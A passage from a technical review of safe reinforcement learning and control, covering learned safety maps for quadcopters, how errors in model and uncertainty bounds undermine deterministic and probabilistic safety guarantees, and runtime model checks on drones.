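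Even at the highest threshold, about one recovery in eleven failed, and that threshold could restrict the learner so much that its final policy was worse. If the probabilities were calibrated and every handover happened exactly at the threshold, the last three success rates would be about 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The actual rates were higher, which suggests the estimates were too cautious, but the comparison is rough because the height rule also triggered some of the handovers.

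On a real Crazyflie, with a threshold of 0.5, the backup controller succeeded in 89 per cent of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the 77 per cent in simulation, because the real drone's learner set target angles and thrust instead of motor speeds, which is generally safer. The map labelled many of the failures as safe, since rotation rates alone could not distinguish them from successful recoveries.

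### Learning the two numbers from recoveries

Choosing good numbers by hand requires a thorough understanding of the system and several rounds of testing. In the 2021 method, Zhou and colleagues need only an approximate model they can simulate. They start the backup controller from many random states and record each starting state, the path that follows, and whether the system recovers.

The program then measures the distance between every pair of paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis so that two similar movements match even if one is slower. It divides each distance by the largest one, then adds 0.01 if only one of the two paths ended in recovery. This small penalty helps separate safe from unsafe states, whereas a large one could obscure the information in the paths.

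The next step is a modified form of t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many variables as a flat map. For each run i, the program converts its distance Ω to every other run j into a probability that j is its neighbour:

- p(j given i) = exp(−Ωᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / the sum of the same expression over all runs other than i

Here σᵢ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σᵢ is 0.1 and there are only two other runs, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, their neighbour probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. The program places the runs on the map so that the neighbour probabilities there match these as closely as possible. Standard t-SNE uses the straight-line distance between data points. With the modified distance, two very different starting states can end up side by side if the drone recovers from them in a similar way.

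But t-SNE gives positions only for the runs it has processed, and a controller also needs a position for each new state. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a neural network to calculate the two map coordinates, which have no physical meaning, from the full state. During operation, the safety check takes one pass through this network and a table lookup, however complicated the dynamics are.

### What each grid cell stores

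The program divides the map into cells and stores three numbers for each, which add up to 1: a belief that a state in the cell is safe, a belief that it is unsafe, and the remaining uncertainty. This format comes from belief function theory, which distinguishes mixed evidence from missing evidence. A cell with many safe and many unsafe outcomes has both beliefs near 0.5 and little uncertainty, while a cell with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1.

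For n outcomes on the real system, the formulas are

- uncertainty = β · exp(−γ · (n − 1))
- belief in safe = (share of safe outcomes) · (1 − uncertainty)

The belief in "unsafe" is calculated in the same way from the share of unsafe outcomes. Suppose the backup controller has taken over five times in a cell and succeeded four times. With the paper's values of β = 0.3 and γ = 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.3 · exp(−1.6), or 0.061. The belief in safety is 0.8 × 0.939, or 0.75, and the belief in "unsafe" is 0.19. The supervisor compares only the belief in safety with its threshold, so uncertainty makes it less likely to treat the state as safe.

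Simulated runs also contribute, but because the simulation may differ from reality, their initial uncertainty is fixed at 0.4, however many runs there are. If nine out of ten simulated runs in a cell are safe, the belief that the cell is safe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. For a cell with fewer than three simulated runs, the initial belief is 0.05 that it is safe and 0.55 that it is unsafe, with an uncertainty of 0.4, so the supervisor initially treats it as unsafe.

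The program combines the two sources in a weighted average, where a source with uncertainty μ has weight (1 − μ)/μ. The five real outcomes have a weight of 15.5 and the simulated data a weight of 1.5. If the cell had almost no simulated runs, the combined belief in safety is 0.69. In such a cell, one successful recovery would raise the belief from 0.05 to 0.45, and a second would raise it to 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, two successes are therefore enough to open the cell to the learner.

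Real outcomes can also change how much the program relies on the simulation. After each real recovery attempt, the program simulates the same starting state and checks whether the two outcomes agree. A Gaussian process then predicts how likely each of the original simulated runs is to agree with reality. If the prediction is precise enough, the program adjusts the beliefs assigned to that run and lowers its uncertainty to no less than 0.1.

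### The quadcopter experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the 2021 method entirely in simulation. The quadcopter had twelve state variables, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. For the training data, they simulated 10,000 recoveries from a height of 2 metres, with the quadcopter starting at any orientation, moving at up to 3 metres per second along each axis and rotating at up to 10 radians per second about each. The map had 60 by 60 cells.

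A second simulation stood in for the real drone. Its mass was 0.8 kg instead of 1 kg, and its maximum lift was 145 newtons instead of 200. These changes partly cancel, so the maximum lift per kilogram falls by only about 9 per cent. The program updated the map after every 20 outcomes.

In the first updates, the map depended mainly on the training simulations. By the hundredth update, after 2,000 outcomes, the "real" results had more influence, and safe and unsafe regions were clearly separated. The Gaussian process contributed little because it works with the full state and had too few outcomes to make confident predictions. The reduction therefore did not solve the dimension problem for that part of the method.

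Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment without a learner. They activated the backup controller at randomly chosen states so that the outcomes would cover the whole range and not depend on a particular task. The experiment shows how well the map can separate states, but not how many crashes it would prevent during learning.

They also compared the learned coordinates with a hand-chosen pair, the forward and sideways speeds. When tilt was limited to 60 degrees and rotation to 3 radians per second, both maps separated safe from unsafe states, and the learned one did slightly better. Over the full range, many cells of the hand-chosen map had values near 0.5, while the learned map still had a clear boundary. The speeds don't indicate which way up the drone is, so they are a weak baseline over the full range. They attribute the choice of speeds to the 2020 work, but the quadcopter there used rotation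 rates, so the experiment doesn't show how well the original reduction would have done.

### What the number does not guarantee

The uncertainty of 0.061 in the worked cell follows from β and γ, which the designer chooses, so it is not a statistical error bound. If the five outcomes were independent runs from a fixed distribution, the formula for sampled runs would give only an upper bound of 66 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. A belief of 0.75 is therefore compatible with a cell in which most states are unsafe.

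Zhou and colleagues prove that the combined belief approaches the observed share of safe outcomes as the number of outcomes grows. But this share, like other sampled estimates, can be misleading after the policy changes, because the new policy may visit different states in the same cell.

More data also cannot correct a poor map, because real outcomes change the beliefs but not the coordinates, which come only from the simulations. If the model differs greatly from reality, many cells may contain both safe and unsafe states. The values of these cells then move towards 0.5 and give the learner little guidance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a higher threshold when the model is unreliable.

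The method also needs failures, because the supervisor finds the boundary of the safe region by extending its estimate until the backup controller starts to fail. In the 2020 paper, Zhou and colleagues state that their framework is suitable only where a reasonable number of failures is tolerable. They considered an absolute safety guarantee for complex systems an open research question.

### Where to collect the simulated data

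The 10,000 starting states in the quadcopter experiment were spread evenly over the chosen range, although a drone visits some of these states far more often than others. In *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) compared even sampling with sampling from a normal distribution fitted to states that the simulated system visits under a random policy. Unlike the quadcopter experiment, this one included a learner, which controlled a simulated three-link pendulum and had to move the tip in a circle without letting the first link hit the ground.

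With a threshold of 0.8 and two links 10 per cent heavier than in the model, the backup controller succeeded in 80.8 per cent of cases when all the training data came from the normal distribution, 91.0 per cent when half came from even sampling, and 99.7 per cent when all of it did. The beliefs stayed fixed during these tests, so the differences come from the initial data. Even sampling includes more unsafe states, which makes the resulting map more cautious. With even sampling alone, the map restricted the learner so much that its final policy earned a lower reward, while the mixture still allowed a satisfactory policy. The pendulum has six state variables, too few to be high-dimensional by the group's own definition.

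The paper also proves an upper bound on the share of real states that the map mislabels. The bound is the sum of three terms: the error on the simulated system, a measure of how far the training states differ from those the real system visits, and the share of states whose true label differs between simulation and reality. Better sampling can reduce the first two but not the third. The engineer does not know the real labels in advance, so the theorem helps in choosing training data but does not give a usable error bound for the map.

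By July 2026, the 2020 framework by Zhou and colleagues had 20 citations in the academic database Scopus and the 2021 method had 19, which is modest for papers of that age. Zhou continued to work on reduced models in a doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Zhou, 2022), and then with a different group in *GenSafe* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024). *GenSafe* builds a reduced version of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results, and adds it to existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. These algorithms are often unreliable early in training because they have too little data to estimate safety accurately.

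## What errors in the learned model do to each kind of estimate

A model learned from little data may differ greatly from the real system, and most safety estimates are only as reliable as the model they use. Zhou and colleagues claim that the performance of deterministic estimates depends strongly on the model's accuracy and that probabilistic estimates require less accuracy. But both kinds need a figure for how wrong the model can be, and that figure can also be wrong.

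### A bound that is too small or too large

In the scalar example, x' = a·x + u, the engineer estimated a as 1.2 and assumed an error of at most 0.1, which limits the planned state to 0.8. Suppose the controller holds the plan at 0.8, but the true coefficient is 1.35, so the error is 0.15. The gap e between the real state and the plan then follows

- e' = 0.5e + 0.15·(0.8 + e) = 0.65e + 0.12

Starting from 0.8, the real state moves to 0.92, 0.998 and 1.05, and eventually settles at 1.14. It breaks the limit of 1 at the third step, although the estimate labelled the starting state safe. Replanning from the measured state does not help, because the limit for the next planned state is then 0.9, and a controller that aims for 0.9 from 0.8 reaches 1.02.

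A careful designer might instead assume an error of 0.5. The gap could then reach 1, which leaves only the origin for the plan. But every permitted state is in fact safe, because the input u = −1.2x brings it to within 0.5 of zero for any coefficient in the assumed range. The table shows the effect of different assumptions when the controller holds the plan at its limit.

| Assumed coefficient error | Limit on the plan | Final state if the true error is 0.15 |
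|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A designer notices a bound that is too large immediately, because the learner can hardly move, but may not notice one that is too small until the system breaks a constraint.

Over-caution also limits safety systems in production cars. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety system, which computes all positions the car could reach in the next 500 milliseconds and checks whether a detected object is among them. It does this only below 35 miles per hour, because at higher speeds the reachable set becomes so large that the system would intervene far too often.

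### How a small error grows

Suppose the model's prediction for one step is wrong by at most ε, and each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. After two steps the error is at most ε + Lε, because the first error grows by a factor of L and the second step adds a new one. After k steps, the bound is

- ε·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

For an ε of 0.01 and an L of 1.2, this error bound is 1.87 after 20 steps. If the system has to stay within 1 of zero, the prediction can't guarantee that it will by then, even though each step is accurate to one per cent of that limit.

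With an ε of 0.01, the bound stays below 1 for 16 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate extends this only to 29 steps. Feedback helps more than greater accuracy because it reduces L. When feedback reduces L to 0.5, as in the scalar example, the total error never exceeds 0.02, even with ε still at 0.01. This only works while the controller has enough input left to make the correction.

A probabilistic calculation can give a smaller margin. If 0.01 is two standard deviations of the one-step error and the errors are independent, two standard deviations of the total after 20 steps are 0.58 instead of 1.87. But a learned model's errors are often not independent, as with Gaussian process predictions over several steps.

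### Where the bounds come from

Set-membership identification can provide bounds by keeping every model that agrees with the data. Suppose the scalar system also has a random disturbance, and the engineer assumes that it never exceeds 0.05 in magnitude. In one experiment, x goes from 0.5 to 0.62 without any input, so a must lie between 1.14 and 1.34. In another, x goes from 0.8 to 0.42 with an input of −0.5, so a must lie between 1.09 and 1.21. Only values between 1.14 and 1.21 agree with both. Further experiments can narrow this interval, and it contains the true coefficient if the assumed limit on the disturbance is correct.

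The engineer can assume a Lipschitz constant for an unknown function, such as the missing force d(x) on Fisac and colleagues' drone. This constant limits how fast the function changes. Suppose d is measured as 0.5 m/s² at an altitude of 1 metre, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s², and changes by at most 1 m/s² per metre. At 1.5 metres, d must then lie between −0.1 and 1.1 m/s². *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) credits Milanese and Novara with popularising this approach in control engineering in 2004.

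Such intervals are narrow only near measured states. With this Lipschitz constant and exact measurements, estimating a function of one variable to within 0.1 over a range of one metre takes five measurements. For a function of twelve variables, the same accuracy takes 5¹², or about 244 million, if distance is the largest difference in any one variable.

Kernels can give tighter bounds. Gaussian process formulas also describe a fixed function whose norm, a measure of its size and roughness, is at most Γ. If the measurements are exact, the function satisfies

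- |d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ s(x)·√(Γ² − ‖μ‖²)

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian process and ‖μ‖ is the norm of the mean. This bound involves no probability. For the same drone measurement, without noise and with the kernel used earlier, it puts d at 1.5 metres between 0.03 and 0.85 if Γ is 1, and between −0.47 and 1.35 if Γ is 2.

In 2021, Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones published deterministic kernel bounds for measurements with bounded noise. In later work with Jiang, they showed how to use convex optimisation to compute the tightest possible interval at each point. The noise can follow any distribution within the assumed limit, but the engineer still has to supply that limit and Γ.

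### What finite data cannot confirm

Data can prove that one of these constants is too small but cannot prove that it is large enough. Suppose the true coefficient in the scalar system is 1.2, so the disturbances in the two experiments were 0.02 and −0.04. If the engineer had assumed a limit of 0.02 on their size, no coefficient would agree with both experiments, which would reveal the mistake. With a limit of 0.03, coefficients between 1.18 and 1.1875 agree with both. This range excludes the true value, but the engineer could not tell that from the data.

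The steepest slope between any two measurements is also only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, because the function could have a narrow spike between them. For the norm, the drone's single measurement of 0.5 rules out values below 0.5, but infinitely many functions with larger norms pass through it. To rule out these functions, the engineer needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the slope can change, and needs a source for that limit too.

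Sometimes the bound comes from physics. Fiedler and colleagues prefer Lipschitz constants to norms partly because a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, which has a clear practical meaning. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that there is currently no known way to derive a norm bound from typical engineering knowledge, and concludes that algorithms relying on such a bound cannot be guaranteed safe in practice.

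Researchers have also tried to estimate the constants from data. Fiedler and colleagues object that estimating a Lipschitz constant requires experiments, which must already be safe when run on a real machine. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety guarantees for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates it. However, Tokmak and colleagues point out that existing estimators of norms and Lipschitz constants are either heuristic or have guarantees that treat the unknown function as random. Such a guarantee can hold for most functions drawn from an assumed distribution but fail for the actual machine.

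### The same mistake in a probability

Suppose the coefficient in the scalar example varies between copies of the same machine, and the engineer assumes that it follows a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.05. With the plan held at 0.8, a machine breaks the limit if its coefficient is above 1.3, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, the probability is 16 per cent. The estimate is too low by a factor of seven, but the engineer could still tell from it that some machines would fail. With a deterministic estimate that assumed an error of at most 0.1, the engineer would have concluded that every machine was safe.

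Suppose the designer accepts a failure probability of only one in 100,000. Under the assumed distribution, this limits the plan to 0.57. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, about 1.6 per cent of machines will break the limit, roughly 1,600 times the rate the designer accepted.

The claim that probabilistic estimates require less model accuracy is therefore plausible for moderate probabilities, such as the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 that Zhou and colleagues used. The same modelling error has a much greater effect on estimates of very small failure probabilities.

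### Confidence bands that are too narrow

The uncertainty estimate from a Gaussian process can also be wrong. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that learns the height of the terrain from noisy measurements. The true height at position p is 0.01·cos(18p), and one stretch of the terrain has no measurements. A regression model built from matching periodic functions predicted the missing stretch well. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel had a wider uncertainty band there. With the wrong functions or kernel settings, the predictions were biased and the bands were too narrow.

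They give no error rates, but a small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the only two measurements are exact and lie on neighbouring peaks, about 0.35 apart, where the height is 0.01. The true height halfway between them is −0.01. The Gaussian process's prediction there depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which the model expects heights to be similar. Let the standard deviation before any measurements be 0.01. With a length scale of 0.1, the model predicts 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.0095, so the truth is about one and a half standard deviations away. With a length scale of 1, it predicts 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, so the truth is more than 90 standard deviations away, beyond any usual safety margin.

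Even with the right kernel, the guarantee doesn't hold if the band's multiplier β is too small. The 2010 formula gives such large values that researchers usually choose a smaller one. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that uses 2, 3 or 4, and note that these choices invalidate the guarantee.

One experiment measured the effect on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, it generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set. With β = 2, the true function left the band at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average. If it describes the variation between functions, the band failed almost every time for some functions and almost never for others, and a user with one unknown function cannot tell which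 group it belongs to.

The failures also led to unsafe experiments. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm that searches for the best controller settings while testing only those it estimates to be safe. They gave it a valid Lipschitz constant, calculated from the true function, and again used β = 2. Of 10,000 runs on one test function, 2,862 tested at least one unsafe setting.

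Newer theory has made the valid bands much narrower. If the assumed noise level is correct, one of the formulas that Fiedler and colleagues recommend becomes

- β = B + √(2γ + 2·ln(1/δ))

where B is the bound on the function's norm, γ is the information in the measurements, and δ is the allowed chance of error. In the case where the 2010 formula gives more than 360, this gives B + 2.8. For the test functions, with a norm of 10, any valid choice by this formula is above 10, five times the value that failed.

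B is now the main obstacle. Like a disturbance bound, it can be too large or too small. *PACSBO* notes that too large a value makes the algorithm overly conservative, while too small a value can make its experiments unsafe.

Fiedler and colleagues respond by removing B from the safety test. Their algorithm, LoSBO, decides which settings are safe using a limit on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. Suppose a setting's measured score is 0.8, the noise is at most 0.1, the score changes by at most 2 per unit, and any score of at least 0.5 is safe. Then every setting within 0.1 units is safe, because its score is at least 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. In effect, they repaired a probabilistic method by giving it a deterministic safety estimate. However, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points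 out that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are also unknown in practice.

### Rare errors and the bell curve

A normal distribution can fit most of the data well and still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose 99 per cent of a model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the rest follow one with standard deviation 5. A single normal distribution fitted to all the errors has a standard deviation of 1.11. It predicts that 4.6 per cent of errors will exceed two standard deviations, while the true share is 3.2 per cent, so the estimate is conservative at this level. But it predicts that only about one error in 1.7 million will exceed five standard deviations, while the true share is about one in 380, more than 4,000 times as high.

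*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) tests for this problem in real data, collected by drones that filmed traffic on German highways. It studies predictions of how human drivers will move, which a self-driving car needs in order to plan around them. The results concern errors in a model of other drivers' behaviour, not of the car itself.

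Cheng and colleagues made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each test situation had close matches in the training data, and the models knew in advance which lane the driver would end up in. Even so, a normal distribution gave roughly correct probabilities only for events with a probability of at least 1 per cent. Below that, its predictions were highly inaccurate, and combining two to four normal distributions did not help. They also tested artificial data with a known distribution. With one kind of non-normal noise, rare violations were more than ten times as frequent as predicted, and more training data did not improve the result.

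The probability of a safety violation must be much smaller for a car. At 0.1 per cent in every ten seconds, a violation will occur about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the probability for human drivers is below one in 10 million, and argue that it should be one in 100 million for self-driving cars. In the published methods they reviewed, no claimed probability was below 0.1 per cent.

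An engineer can avoid assuming a distribution by drawing a boundary around the observed paths that leaves out only the desired fraction. As with sampled runs, the data required grow in inverse proportion to that fraction. Extrapolating from their results, Cheng and colleagues found that a fraction of one in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Cheng and colleagues also cite a theorem from learning theory which suggests that other methods cannot need substantially less data.

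A very wide band makes a probabilistic estimate over-cautious, as a large disturbance bound does to a deterministic one. For a probability of about one in 10 million, the predicted region for a single car extended into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive beside it.

Cheng and colleagues propose adding rules that drivers must always follow. For example, a driver may not pretend to give way to a merging car and then accelerate into it. Such rules would exclude some dangerous events, so the car would not have to estimate their probability. Like LoSBO, this proposal replaces part of a probabilistic estimate with a fixed bound, and its guarantee would no longer hold if a driver broke the rules.

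### Checking the model during operation

No finite data set can confirm a bound in advance, but a controller can keep checking the bound while the system runs. Fisac and colleagues include a confidence test for this in their drone's safety filter, and it can trigger the backup controller even while the safety margin V is positive.

The check uses the Gaussian process for the missing force d(x). Suppose the earlier calculation assumed that d is within 0.98 m/s² of zero at some state, which is a 95 per cent interval for a standard deviation of 0.5. New measurements nearby then move the predicted value to 0.8. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5, the probability that d is inside the old interval falls from 95 to 64 per cent. If the designer has set the minimum at, say, 80 per cent, the backup controller takes over. The check takes very little time, whereas recomputing the whole safe region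 can take seconds or minutes.

The drone can often stay safe even if the model is wrong in some places. Fisac and colleagues prove that, for the backup controller to keep V at or above a level such as 0.1, the disturbance bound only has to be correct at the states where V is exactly 0.1. An error closer to the ground does not matter if the drone never gets there. The filter should therefore intervene early, while the drone is still in a region that the model describes well.

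Ideally, the filter would calculate the probability that the bound holds along the whole of such a boundary. The numerical methods available at the time could handle only about 25 points at once, so the experiments used the probability at the current state. This gives only a local guarantee. The backup controller will keep V from falling at the current moment with at least that probability, but the drone could still crash later.

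One flight tested the check with a safe region learned from too little data. The drone started with an assumed disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² in either direction. After ten seconds of flight, the program fitted a Gaussian process and took about two seconds to compute a new safe region, which turned out to be too large. The measured disturbance soon approached the edge of the predicted interval, and the backup controller intervened several times to keep the drone away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the program computed a third region, between the first two in size. Low confidence triggered no further interventions after that.

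In another experiment, a smaller drone flew slowly up and down with a bound of 2 m/s², which more than covered the normal model error. After about 45 seconds, the team started a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The controller that kept the drone level had to work harder, which disturbed the drone's vertical motion. The drone struck the ground several times without the check, but when the check was on, the filter detected the mismatch near the floor and kept the drone out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

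This shows that a check can restore a guarantee whose bound has become wrong, at least for a disturbance that builds up gradually as the drone descends. The published results compare individual flights of a system with two state variables, so they do not show how often the check would fail.

The check would also work in the scalar example with a true coefficient of 1.35. After the first step, the state is 0.92 instead of the planned 0.8. The error of 0.12 exceeds the assumed bound of 0.1, so the controller can detect that the bound is wrong two steps before the state would pass 1. It can then abandon the plan and apply u = −1.2x, which brings the state to 0.14.

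More generally, the state cannot leave the tube until at least one error exceeds the bound, because the proof covers every sequence of smaller errors. But the controller can detect such an error too late. If a gust pushes the state from 0.8 to 1.05 in a single step, the state has already crossed the limit by the time a measurement contradicts the bound. Measurement noise also makes detection harder. If each measurement can be off by 0.05, the controller cannot tell whether an apparent error of 0.12 exceeds the bound of 0.1. It must then either intervene and risk a false alarm, or wait for stronger evidence while the state moves closer to the limit.
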